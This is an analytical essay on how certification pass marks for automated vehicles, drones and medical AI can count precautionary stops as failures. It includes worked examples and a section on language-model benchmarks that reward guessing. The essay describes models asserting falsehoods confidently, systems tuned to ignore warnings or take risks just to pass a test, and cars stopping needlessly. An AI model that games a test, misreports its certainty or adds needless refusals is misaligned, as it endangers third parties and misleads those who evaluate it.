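# Certification thresholds that count precaution as failure: automated vehicles, drones, medical AI and weapons

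## What certification tests measure and where precaution enters

In certification, an authority, or a manufacturer answerable to one, establishes that a product is fit for use. For machines that act without a person at the controls, such as driverless cars, delivery drones, diagnostic software and some weapons, part of the evidence is a record of trips driven, flights flown, patients diagnosed or targets hit. Before that record can be used to judge a machine, someone has to decide which events count as successes and which as failures.

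The decision is easy when the machine crashes or finishes its job without incident. It is harder when the machine breaks off because going on might hurt someone. For example, a car brakes for a pedestrian and blocks the lane, or a drone lands in a field short of a crowded park. The pedestrian and the people in the park are third parties, people outside the machine's task whom it may harm. A precautionary action is stopping, slowing, landing, referring or calling off the task for their sake. In a record of finished tasks, such an action can look exactly like a breakdown. Medicine has the same scoring problem, although the person at risk is usually the patient, who is hardly outside the task.

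### Four routes to certification

Approval procedures for road vehicles differ by jurisdiction. Under the European Union's (2024) regulation on vehicle approval, a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle, or a system or component of one, meets the legal and technical requirements, a process called type approval. In the United States, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the federal road safety agency does not certify vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own products against the federal safety standards and must take "reasonable care" in doing so. A state may also require a permit. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy commercially. Each testing phase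 requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS), meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum put identical rules under two treaties. Countries recognise one another's approvals only under the older treaty; the United States, Canada and China use the other one. The version with mutual recognition is not yet law. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified that treaty's members that they had six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

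The fullest approval a drone can receive from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, is a type certificate, which FAA's *Certification* describes as approval of the design of the aircraft and all its parts. Because the FAA's standards for crewed aircraft fit drones badly, it created a separate path, "durability and reliability" testing, which *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* sets out. It has published criteria for drones from companies including Amazon, Zipline and Wing. A declaration of compliance is less demanding. In it, the maker of a small drone meant to fly over people declares that it has shown, by a method the FAA accepts, that the drone meets the safety requirements. The regulation, which eCFR's *Declaration of compliance* reproduces, lets the FAA inspect the maker's facilities and data and rescind its acceptance later. A proposed rule for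 flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, would also be less demanding than type certification. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes how aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds could enter service based on industry consensus standards, without traditional airworthiness certificates. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final text was still under federal review in early December 2026, with a statutory deadline of 7 December.

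A medical device needs market authorisation, a regulator's permission to sell it for a stated purpose. IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system to get that permission in the United States, as its maker announced through the University of Iowa Research Park (2018). The evidence came from a clinical trial that compared the software with the best existing diagnostic method. The University of Iowa (2018) reported that IDx-DR exceeded every target the investigators had set in advance for sensitivity (how reliably it identifies people who have the disease) and specificity (how reliably it clears people who do not). Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* notes that the software gives one of its two results only if the images are good enough. A patient whose images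 are too poor is a declined case, one in which the system gives no result or takes no action and leaves the matter to someone else. A positive result that sends the patient to a specialist is not a declined case, because the software has completed its task.

Weapons go through two largely separate procedures, and passing one does not show that a weapon would pass the other. In acceptance testing, a defence ministry checks whether the system it ordered performs as specified, often by counting hits or completed missions. Legal review determines whether the state may use the weapon at all. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

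### From an event to a verdict

These procedures differ, but any test that ends in pass or fail must follow the same steps. Someone defines an event, counts how often it happens, combines the count with other measures and compares the result with a pass mark, the value the system must reach. Robert Myers and Zeyn Saigol, two engineers at a British transport innovation centre, set out these steps in unusual detail in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020). The paper proposes a way for a computer to judge the enormous number of simulated drives that approval of an ADS would need.

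In their scheme a script reads the log of each simulated drive: speeds, distances, the time left before a collision. If the car broke a rule that it must never break, the drive is a fail. Otherwise the script assigns a severity level, for instance on a four-step scale from cosmetic damage to life-threatening or fatal injury. One severity level means little by itself, so the evaluator runs many variations of the same kind of situation, sampled to match how often each occurs on real roads, and works out the share that reach each level. The regulator has meanwhile stated how often it will tolerate such outcomes per hour of driving. Dividing that tolerable rate, λ, by the number of times per hour that the situation arises, e, gives the acceptable share of test drives:

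$$l^{\text{acceptable}} = \frac{\lambda}{e}$$

Suppose the regulator tolerates one outcome of a given severity in 10,000 hours, and the situation comes up twice an hour. Then no more than one test drive in 20,000 may end in an outcome of that severity or worse. If worse outcomes didn't count, a car could meet the limit on driving too close to others by hitting them instead.

Precaution enters at the first step, when someone defines the events. Myers and Saigol want an ADS to allow for unreasonable behaviour by other road users, but say the evaluator must balance this against the need to make progress. They also want it to be considerate, and their example of apparently inconsiderate or confusing behaviour is gentle braking for something that humans cannot see yet. They would accept such braking occasionally in return for other benefits, such as smoother traffic. Still, a car that senses dangers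 before the drivers around it do could be marked down each time it responds to one, even though responding lowers its rate of collisions.

A test can measure quite precisely how much caution disrupts traffic while providing almost no estimate of the deaths it prevents. Myers and Saigol assume a tolerable rate of one very severe outcome in ten million test drives, roughly in line with fatal crashes in Britain. Ten million simulated drives without such an outcome would not demonstrate that the car meets the standard, because a car exactly at the limit would have a clean record 37 per cent of the time. Demonstrating it at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about thirty million clean drives. An evaluator can instead presume the car safe until the data show otherwise, but, as Myers and Saigol point out, failing to prove a car unsafe does not prove it safe. Braking events, by contrast,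 are common, and a few thousand drives are enough to estimate their rate quite well.

### Gates and weighted averages

How the evaluator combines measures matters just as much. A gate is a condition whose violation fails the test, or sets the score to zero, regardless of the other measures. Myers and Saigol use a gate for collisions in which everybody else behaved reasonably. A single such collision in a single simulated drive means the whole ADS has not met the standard. With a weighted average, the evaluator multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results, so a good value on one measure can make up for a poor value on another.

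Suppose a score gives half its weight to the room a car leaves around pedestrians and half to the trips it completes, each on a scale of 0 to 100. The completion half is a progress term, the part of a score that rewards distance covered, speed or tasks finished. A car with 70 for room and 100 for completion averages 85, and so does a car with 95 for room and 75 for completion. A pass mark based on the average can't distinguish between them, so a developer who knows the weights can choose whichever design costs less to build. Adding a gate that fails any car scoring below 80 for room would reject the first car, which crowds pedestrians, but putting that gate on completion instead would reject the second, more careful car. A gate therefore protects third parties only if it applies to the right measure.

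Several measures that bear on precaution have no pass mark. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the UN rules explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. California now collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The California DMV presents these as reporting duties, although it can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations or speeds when public safety calls for it. A reported count of hard stops may embarrass a company, but the same count can keep its car off the street if approval depends on it. Universities and companies also use research benchmarks to rank driving software in simulation, but these do not decide which vehicles are allowed on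 the road. Myers and Saigol's own scheme was a proposal, and as far as they knew nobody had yet used the scenario library behind it in a real ADS test.

### Four outcomes in two columns

Under any certification regime, an encounter with a possible danger has four outcomes, because the danger is either real or not and the system either holds back or goes ahead.

| | System holds back | System goes ahead |
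|---|---|---|
| **Danger is real** | Needed stop: the third party is safe, the task unfinished | Harm, or a lucky escape; the task may well be finished |
| **No danger** | Needless stop: nobody was at risk, the task unfinished | Nobody was at risk, the task finished |

A test that records only whether a task was completed does not show whether stopping was necessary. Necessary and needless stops both count as "not completed", while a car that misses a child by a hand's breadth counts as having completed its trip, just like a car that drove down an empty street. Counting collisions as well would identify some of the unsafe completed trips, but it would not separate necessary stops from needless ones, because neither involves a collision.

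The trial of IDx-DR could fill in all four cells because the investigators knew from an independent diagnosis which patients were ill. Sensitivity describes the top row and specificity the bottom one. Road and flight tests can seldom fill in all four. On a test track, engineers know whether the object in front of the car is a dummy pedestrian or a steel plate in the road. If the car brakes hard for the plate, they can record a false activation, a protective action triggered when there is no danger. On a public street, the stop itself often removes the evidence of whether it was needed, and engineers have to reconstruct whether anyone would have been hurt if the car had kept going.

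### Justified, unwarranted and ability-limited caution

Even a complete table would not show whether the system behaved well, because it sorts encounters by outcome, and the system had to act before the outcome was known. For example, a car on a residential street might stop because a figure, half hidden at the front edge of a van at the kerb, could be about to step out.

Stopping is justified caution if a competent driver with the same view would also have stopped, even if the figure turns out to be a man who is waiting for a friend and doesn't intend to cross. That stop appears in the table as needless, but the decision was right, and a test that counts it as a failure penalises the car for not knowing what the man would do.

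Suppose instead that the figure has its back to the road and is lifting boxes into the van from the pavement, with plenty of room to pass. A competent driver would slow a little and go by. A car that stops dead and waits for half a minute shows unwarranted caution, meaning a precautionary action that a competent agent in the same position would not have taken. The stop would still be unwarranted if a box happened to fall into the road at that moment.

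Or the figure may be a hand truck with a coat over it. Anyone with decent eyesight could tell, but the car's cameras show only a blur of about the right height. Given that blur, the car is right to stop, and training it not to would be reckless. A car with better cameras would have driven on. This is ability-limited caution, which is right given how poorly the system perceives or predicts, but which a more able system would not need.

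The stop for the hand truck looks justified if the competent agent is assumed to have only the car's blurred image, but unwarranted if it is assumed to have a human's view through the windscreen. Road rules compare the car with a reference driver, a human or modelled driver whose behaviour in the same situation serves as the standard. The UN rules suggest using the human's view. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, says they require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. The car with the blurred image falls short of that standard because of its perception, so engineers should fix the cameras and leave the braking rule alone. A log entry that reads "trip not completed" doesn't show which of the two needs changing, and most tests don't collect enough evidence to tell.

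## How a pass mark can favour going ahead over holding back

The crudest score an evaluator could give for one encounter is 1 if the machine completes its task and 0 otherwise. A car that stops because a figure might step into the road gets 0, and so does a car that drives on and hits the figure. If the chance that going ahead ends well is p, going ahead scores p on average, while holding back always scores 0. Going ahead therefore has the better average score whenever p is above zero, even if the car has only one chance in a hundred of getting past without hitting anybody.

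If a developer tries several versions of the driving software and keeps whichever scores highest, that version will be one that goes ahead rather than holds back. This happens even if the software doesn't calculate that going ahead scores better, and whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

### Putting a price on errors

An evaluator can change the incentive by charging for errors. Suppose a success earns 1, a declined case earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number the evaluator picks, at least 0 and less than 1. The expected score for going ahead is then

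$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)\,t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Because 1 − t is positive, the result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

Setting t to 0 brings back the blunt score. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. An evaluator who dislikes negative marks can instead give t points for each declined case and none for an error. The machine still does better by going ahead only when its chance of success is above t.

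Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or smudged print as a problem of weighing consequences. A machine that can't make out a letter may give its best guess or refuse to answer, and the right choice depends on how bad each outcome would be. The resulting rule is now called Chow's rule. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, a correct answer carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of c. The machine should refuse whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. If c is 0.2, it should answer only when that probability is above 80 per cent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above the threshold isn't needed, because 88 per cent and 96 per cent lead to the same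 decision.

The penalty formula is Chow's rule in different units. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, shows that the two match when c equals 1 − t, so a refusal cost of 0.2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4 points. Jiang also proves that when there are only two possible answers, declining brings no gain until t passes one half, because the likelier answer is always at least 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 1 point therefore never makes it worth declining a yes-or-no question, although a scheme that gives 1 point for a success and takes 1 off for an error may look balanced. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method that uses this scheme to train language models, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and notes that these rewards fix the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are.

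In 1970 Chow worked out how errors fall as refusals rise. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the first refusals remove many errors and later ones remove fewer and fewer.

### Guessing by language models, and the replies

The same arithmetic became widely known through a dispute about chatbots. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most of these tests mark an answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The paper proves that under such marking, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticises four other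 benchmarks on the same grounds and adds that they can't distinguish an appropriate refusal from a failure, which is also true of a log of completed trips.

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for errors in each question. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested how the choice of score would affect a developer considering a safeguard. The safeguard had a model answer each question twice, compare the two answers and decline if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it cut wrong answers from about 28 to about 9 per cent. It also cut right answers from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected it. When the question stated a scale equivalent to losing 1 point for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three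 models in the experiment showed the same pattern.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the diagnosis. They argue that no change in scoring can remove the falsehoods, because a language model continues text in a statistically plausible way, with no internal way to detect gaps in its knowledge and no means of withholding an answer. They would add a separate program that checks each claim and forces a refusal when the claim fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues instead that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The claim that models cannot withhold an answer is too strong, because all four models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose.

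It is much less clear whether models decline at the right moments. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions, told them the penalty for a wrong answer and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models almost never declined, even at a penalty of 100 points, where answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99 per cent sure. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied smaller open models and found that wording mattered far more than stakes. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. The line had made the models much more reluctant to answer but no more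 sensitive to risk. An evaluator who sees a car stop more often should likewise be wary of assuming that it has become more sensitive to risk.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that declined even 30 per cent of their questions. If that is right, a developer who fixes the benchmark will still be constrained by how many refusals customers will tolerate.

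These replies are mostly about whether a language model can act on the incentive, or whether anyone would buy one that did. They don't refute the arithmetic. Whether the system itself can act on the incentive matters less for a certified vehicle, because the developer can read the pass mark and adjust how readily the car stops.

### From one encounter to a hundred

A certification test usually compares a total score across encounters with a pass mark, which changes the incentive in a way that the penalty formula doesn't capture. The following invented example uses simple numbers to keep the sums easy.

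A test consists of 100 encounters on city streets. In 88 of them the way is plainly clear. The other 12 are ambiguous because somebody may be about to step out, and a car that proceeds has a 5 per cent chance of hitting them. To pass, a car must complete at least 90 encounters and have no collisions.

Vehicle A always proceeds. It passes if it gets through all 12 ambiguous encounters without hitting anyone, and the chance of that is

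$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

Vehicle B stops at all 12 and never hits anyone, but it fails every time because it completes only 88 encounters, two short of the pass mark. Even with a strict condition on collisions, the evaluator favours the other car, which passes 54 per cent of the time but would hit someone in nearly half of all tests.

A developer who cares only about passing can do better than either. The pass mark allows ten stops, so the design most likely to pass stops at ten of the ambiguous encounters and drives through the other two. It passes about 90 per cent of the time. Those two encounters are no safer than the rest, and the car takes the risk only because it has used up its permitted stops.

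A pass mark therefore does not penalise every declined case equally. The car can stop ten times without affecting its result, but an eleventh stop means it fails the test. Once it has used its ten stops, it is in the same position as under the blunt score from the start of this section, where any chance of getting through is better than none. Even if going ahead at that point were 99 per cent certain to hurt someone, the remaining 1 per cent would be the car's only chance of passing.

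If the pass mark is lowered to 85, Vehicle B completes 88 and passes every time, while Vehicle A still passes 54 per cent of the time. This change of five completions reverses which design a developer would want to build, even though neither the cars' driving nor the danger on the streets has changed.

### Leaving the stops out of the count

An evaluator who thinks it unfair to fail Vehicle B might leave stops out of the count and require a car to complete 90 per cent of the encounters in which it did not stop. Vehicle B would then pass, with 88 completions out of 88.

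So does Vehicle C, which stops at 60 encounters: the 12 ambiguous ones and 48 where the way was clear. It has 40 completions out of 40 and no collisions, so the evaluator can't tell it from Vehicle B by this count. Its extra stops delay passengers and the traffic behind but protect nobody, an extreme case of the diminishing returns that Chow described.

| | Stops | Chance of passing: 90 of 100 | Chance of passing: 85 of 100 | Chance of passing: 90%, stops left out |
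|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Vehicle B | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle C | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A car that finished one encounter and then parked for the rest of the day would also pass. A test therefore needs a progress requirement, which sets a minimum amount of work the machine must do.

Penalising errors doesn't remove the need for a pass mark. When Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at 3 or 9 points, all four leading models scored below zero without the safeguard. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and beaten them all, though it would be useless. Moon cites research in which a model trained with the option to decline ended up always declining.

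One way to prevent this is to require a minimum level of coverage, which is the share of cases the system handles itself. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares three ways of controlling refusals. An evaluator can assign a penalty to each refusal, as in Chow's rule, cap the error rate among accepted cases and maximize coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimize errors. The invented test uses the third method by requiring vehicles to complete 90 encounters, but that minimum is too high for these streets. With a minimum of 85, Vehicle B would pass and Vehicle C would fail. To set it there, the evaluator has to know roughly how many encounters in a hundred would make a competent driver stop.

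### When a threshold leaves caution alone

A pass mark with enough slack does not penalise justified caution. It has to allow comfortably more uncompleted tasks than the number of stops a competent driver would make on the same route, because routes vary. Suppose each of the 100 encounters independently has a 12 per cent chance of being ambiguous, rather than exactly 12 being ambiguous. Vehicle B would then meet more than 15 ambiguous encounters in about one test out of seven, and would fail even with the lower pass mark of 85. If a test allows no uncompleted tasks, a vehicle fails it by making a single justified stop.

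Slack removes the penalty for stopping, but going ahead becomes less attractive only if an error is penalised more heavily than a declined case. In the invented test, a collision and an eleventh stop both result in a fail. If the evaluator instead added up points, with 1 for each completion and 0 for each stop, a collision would have to lose more than 19 points before stopping became the better choice at a 5 per cent risk. The penalties of 3 and 9 points suggested for chatbots would be too small. At a risk of one in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed 9,999 points. A regulator using such a score would be stating publicly how many completed encounters it considers equal to one injured pedestrian, and avoiding that may be part of the appeal of a gate.

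A gate on collisions discourages risk only if collisions are likely to occur during the test. Vehicle A passes as often as it does because 12 ambiguous encounters are too few to reveal its risk reliably. In a test ten times as long, with 120 ambiguous encounters, its chance of a clean record falls to about 0.2 per cent. But a 5 per cent risk is enormous by the standards of real driving. If the risk were one in 10,000, Vehicle A would complete even the longer test without a collision almost 99 per cent of the time. The evaluator would then face the same problem as in Myers and Saigol's scheme, where a clean record shows little without a huge number of drives. Longer tests also don't help Vehicle B if the pass mark rises in proportion. It would complete 880 of 1,000 encounters, 20 short of the 900 it needs.

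## Drone reliability tests that count a precautionary landing as failure

The FAA's durability and reliability testing for drones comes close to allowing no uncompleted tasks. The maker flies the drone for an agreed number of hours. If the drone comes down even once, however gently, in a place not designated beforehand, that counts as a failure.

The FAA issues separate criteria for each drone model, though most of the wording is the same. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5 cover a 38-pound battery-powered rotorcraft for delivering medical supplies and packages. Flirtey planned to fly it at up to 400 feet, beyond the pilot's sight and over people, with one pilot responsible for as many as 20 aircraft. A drone of that weight could kill somebody if it fell, so a demanding test seems reasonable.

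### The flight test

The main test is in section D&R.300. The maker must complete it without any failure that leads to loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment (the drone leaves the area it is supposed to stay in) or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

The flights have to cover everything the maker wants approval for, including the worst combinations of distance, load, wind, weather and number of drones per pilot. Once an aircraft has started testing, all its flights go into the record, so the maker can't choose which ones to report. The maker also can't use exceptionally skilled pilots or do extra maintenance.

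The criteria don't state how many hours the drone must fly, because that depends on the planned operation. For example, the FAA says a drone doing farm work in the countryside would need fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The FAA first proposed tying the test to the population density below the drone, but dropped the idea because density doesn't always reflect how many people are there during a flight. A route through a city may follow a strip of parkland, and an industrial district with few residents may be crowded during working hours.

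The proposal did not define "loss of flight", and a commenter asked whether it covered a drone that couldn't continue its flight plan but could land safely. The FAA responded by defining it as a drone's "inability to complete its flight as planned", up to and including the landing originally planned. The definition covers collisions, severe loss of height, and opening a parachute if the drone then lands outside the designated recovery zone. A parachute slows the fall and so makes the drone less likely to injure someone, but in this test a parachute landing outside that zone counts as loss of flight, just as a collision does.

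The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2, a delivery drone of up to 89 pounds, contain the same definition. The FAA (2022) also based its criteria for the Wingcopter 198 US on durability and reliability testing. After the FAA publishes criteria, a maker must still pass the tests to receive a type certificate. Matternet did so with its M2 in September 2022, and Airobotics did so with its Optimus-1EX a year later.

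### What the drone companies asked for

One commenter wanted to know what percentage of failures the FAA would accept. The FAA replied that no percentage was acceptable.

Some drones carry a health monitor, which checks the aircraft's systems and starts a landing before a fault can cause a loss of control. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, suggested that such a landing should not invalidate the test if the drone comes down somewhere safe. The FAA answered that recovery zones may differ between designs, but that any emergency or unplanned landing outside a designated landing area would be a test failure.

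That answer depends only on where the drone lands, not why. Suppose a motor overheats and the monitor puts the drone down in an empty field. Landing was right, but a drone with a better motor would have finished its delivery. This is ability-limited caution, and a reliability test has good reason to count it as a failure. Now suppose the motors are fine, but a rescue helicopter is working beside the route and the drone lands in the same field to keep out of its way. If a competent pilot would have done the same, the landing is justified caution and is no evidence that the drone is unreliable.

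The Coalition asked only about the first kind of landing, but the FAA's reply is broad enough to cover both. A maker might argue that nothing failed in the second kind, since D&R.300 refers to failures that result in a bad outcome. That seems a fair reading of the rule, but the FAA's reply makes no exception for such landings.

The Coalition also asked that one failure not automatically restart the count of test flights. It wanted the maker to be able to trace the cause, fix it and show that the fix works. Another commenter asked the FAA to accept fewer flight hours from a maker that could supply an analysis predicting the drone's reliability. The FAA said that the point of the test was to accumulate flight hours successfully and that it did not intend to make analysis part of the process. It left the details to the method of compliance that it would agree with each maker, without settling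 whether a failure restarts the count.

### Two drones in a test without failures

This example and its numbers are invented. Two drones have the same motors, batteries and sensors. On average, once in every 1,000 flights, each gets a warning that might mean serious trouble. Drone L always responds by landing on the nearest clear ground, outside the recovery zone, and never hurts anybody. Drone F always flies on, getting home 19 times out of 20 and crashing the other time. A drone fails the 1,000-flight test if it crashes or lands outside the recovery zone even once.

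If a drone has a probability q of such an event on each flight, its chance of getting through n flights without one is

$$(1-q)^n$$

For Drone L, q is 1/1,000, so it passes about 37 per cent of the time. Only one in 20 of Drone F's warnings ends in a crash, so its q is 1/20,000 and it passes about 95 per cent of the time.

| | Off-zone landings per 100,000 flights | Crashes per 100,000 flights | Chance of passing | Chance of passing if only crashes count |
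|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone L | 100 | 0 | 37% | 100% |
| Drone F | 0 | 5 | 95% | 95% |

A longer test widens the gap. In a test of 10,000 flights, Drone F passes about 61 per cent of the time, while Drone L passes about once in 22,000 attempts.

Restarting the count after each failure also puts the careful drone at a disadvantage. If the maker keeps flying until it has 1,000 clean flights in a row, Drone F needs about 1,025 flights on average and Drone L about 1,720. To match Drone F's 95 per cent, Drone L's maker has to make off-zone landings 20 times rarer. It could do this by buying better motors or, more cheaply, by changing the software so that the drone ignores most warnings. Either change earns the same credit under D&R.300, although the second makes Drone L very like Drone F.

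The last column of the table gives one reason to favour the FAA's rule, however. If only crashes counted, as the Coalition proposes, the test would be fairer to Drone L, which would always pass. But Drone F would also pass 95 per cent of the time, because a thousand flights are too few to catch a drone that crashes once in 20,000. Unplanned landings are frequent enough to measure, and they can be a sign of worn motors and failing batteries long before a crash.

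### The FAA's reasons

The Coalition repeated both requests two years later, when the FAA was writing criteria for the Hummingbird, a delivery drone of about 15 pounds made by Wing. The FAA gave a fuller reply in the drone's *Airworthiness Criteria*, published in the Federal Register in January 2024. It acknowledged that a system that lands the drone at a potentially safer site that the operator doesn't control "may provide a safety benefit", but said it would still count the landing as a failure unless it had accepted the site in the flight test plan. It explained that D&R.300 measures the drone's reliability, while a separate section, D&R.305, deals with the consequences of failures.

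Under the exception for accepted sites, a maker can propose emergency landing sites along each route before testing starts, and a landing at an accepted site would not count as a failure. This gives the drone some of the freedom it needs to land as a precaution, provided it is within reach of a site when trouble arises and the site is empty when it gets there. The exception also gives the FAA a chance to inspect the sites beforehand.

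The FAA now said that a failure might or might not add test hours, and could reset the total to zero, depending on how much redesign was needed to make the incident unlikely to recur. That makes sense for a broken motor mount. It is harder to say what the redesign should be when a health monitor did what its designers intended, because making the monitor less ready to order a landing would also make the incident less likely to recur.

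D&R.305 tests how a drone responds to failures that engineers cause deliberately. The maker must show that a probable failure of the propulsion, the radio link to the pilot, satellite navigation or certain other equipment does not lead to loss of control or containment. The FAA requires these tests at the most critical phase of flight and with the highest number of drones per pilot. D&R.305 does not count loss of flight or landing outside the recovery area as a failure. A drone that lands in an unplanned field inside its permitted area can therefore pass D&R.305 if a technician cut the GPS signal, but would fail D&R.300 if the fault was spontaneous.

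The two tests don't contradict each other, because one measures how often the drone breaks down and the other measures how well it copes. Neither can replace the other, but they affect design unequally. D&R.305 requires a demonstration with particular kinds of equipment, while D&R.300 penalises every unplanned off-zone landing throughout the flight campaign. A developer could therefore build a drone that responds well to the listed failures but is unlikely to land for any other problem.

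Another section, D&R.310, requires the maker to demonstrate that the pilot can discontinue a flight safely, reroute the drone, abort a take-off and abort a landing. Honeywell, an aerospace manufacturer, asked the FAA to let an automatic system discontinue or reroute the flight instead of the pilot. The FAA refused because the pilot is directly responsible for the aircraft and must be able to command whatever safety requires. The test therefore shows that a person can call off a flight, but not that the drone will call one off by itself when it should, which matters if the person is also watching 19 other drones. D&R.310 also requires a design that guards against discontinuing a flight inadvertently, which is sensible given the risk of needless landings.

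The FAA could also object that Drone L's landings are harmless only because the example assumes so. A drone that comes down outside its recovery zone may land on a road or in a playground. Suppose an off-zone landing injures someone with probability h and a crash does so with probability c. Drone L lands 20 times for every time that Drone F crashes, so it injures fewer people only if

$$h < \frac{c}{20}$$

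If one crash in ten injures someone, fewer than one early landing in 200 can be allowed to do so. Landing in an empty field would probably meet that condition, but landing on a busy shopping street might not. A maker that wants credit for early landings should have to show that its drone can tell the two places apart.

The FAA did not use this argument in its replies to the Coalition, but its dispute with Wing over D&R.310 shows that it takes the danger seriously. When it proposed the Wing criteria, the FAA wrote that tests must show that any landing "always stays well clear of all people and other obstacles". Wing and three industry groups objected that no person or machine could meet a standard that used words like "any" and "always". According to the Federal Register, the FAA replied that it had chosen strong language because Wing's drone relies on automated onboard decisions rather than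 a pilot's actions. Such a drone must also avoid hazards on the ground during forced landings and aborted missions. The FAA then softened the demand somewhat, saying that a test result is acceptable if it creates no unsafe condition and that the test plans would define "well clear".

The FAA also relied heavily on flight hours because it had given up most of the analysis used for crewed aircraft, where regulators ask for a detailed account of how each system might fail and what would follow. It considered this inappropriate for a drone as small and simple as the F4.5, and preferred to test the drone as a whole. It also rejected a suggestion from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, that makers of critical software should follow a structured development process. The FAA therefore had to get its assurance from the flights, which may be why it was unwilling to let makers explain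 individual failures away. This approach is cheaper for a small company than certifying every component, but without more analysis it is harder to tell whether a particular landing was a symptom of poor engineering or a sound response to danger.

### Parachutes and the European approach

EASA asked whether a manufacturer would have to demonstrate things that don't happen in a successful flight, such as deploying an emergency recovery system. The FAA said no. Manufacturers don't have to test the function of equipment that the drone doesn't need for normal operation, and the flights only have to show that carrying it doesn't interfere with the drone's operation.

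A parachute can therefore hurt a drone's result in D&R.300 but can't improve it. If the parachute never opens, it doesn't affect the result. If it opens and carries the drone outside the recovery zone, that counts as a failure, even if it prevented a crash. The crash would also have been a failure, so opening at the last moment doesn't make the result worse. Opening early can, because the drone might have recovered without the parachute. This gives makers a reason to set the trigger late, and over a crowd a late trigger could leave too little height for the parachute to work.

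Drone makers must list "flight essential" parts, whose failure could cause loss of flight or an unrecoverable loss of control, and set maintenance instructions or a life limit for each. A commenter on the Flirtey criteria wanted a part's failure to count only where it put third parties at risk. The FAA refused because the same part would then be essential over a town but not over a desert. It added that a part remains essential even if the drone can land safely without it. This is reasonable for a maintenance list, because a mechanic needs to know which parts to replace wherever the drone flies. It is less persuasive as a reason for ignoring third parties when scoring a test, especially as the FAA already varies the required flight hours with the surroundings.

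The FAA does give credit for parachutes later, when an operator applies for the separate approval needed to fly a certified drone. The FAA said in the Federal Register that this approval takes account of risk-reducing features, such as a parachute, if the maker proposes them as part of the design. But the drone must first pass the flight test to be certified.

European rules put much more weight on that later stage. For many drone flights that carry some risk, the operator works through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which rates the danger to people on the ground and then lowers that rating for safety measures the operator takes. EASA asked how the FAA's flight test fitted with this method. The FAA declined to compare them, saying that SORA leads to permission for an operation, not a type certificate.

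The main differences concern containment and flight termination. Under SORA, the operator defines a flight volume and a ground buffer around it, and must show that the drone won't stray beyond the buffer. One recognised way to show this is to cut the power so that the drone comes down inside the buffer. European product rules for class C5 and C6 drones go further and require a way to terminate the flight that works independently of the automatic flight controls and forces the drone to descend. An early end to the flight is then evidence that a safety function works, provided the drone comes down where the operator has planned for it.

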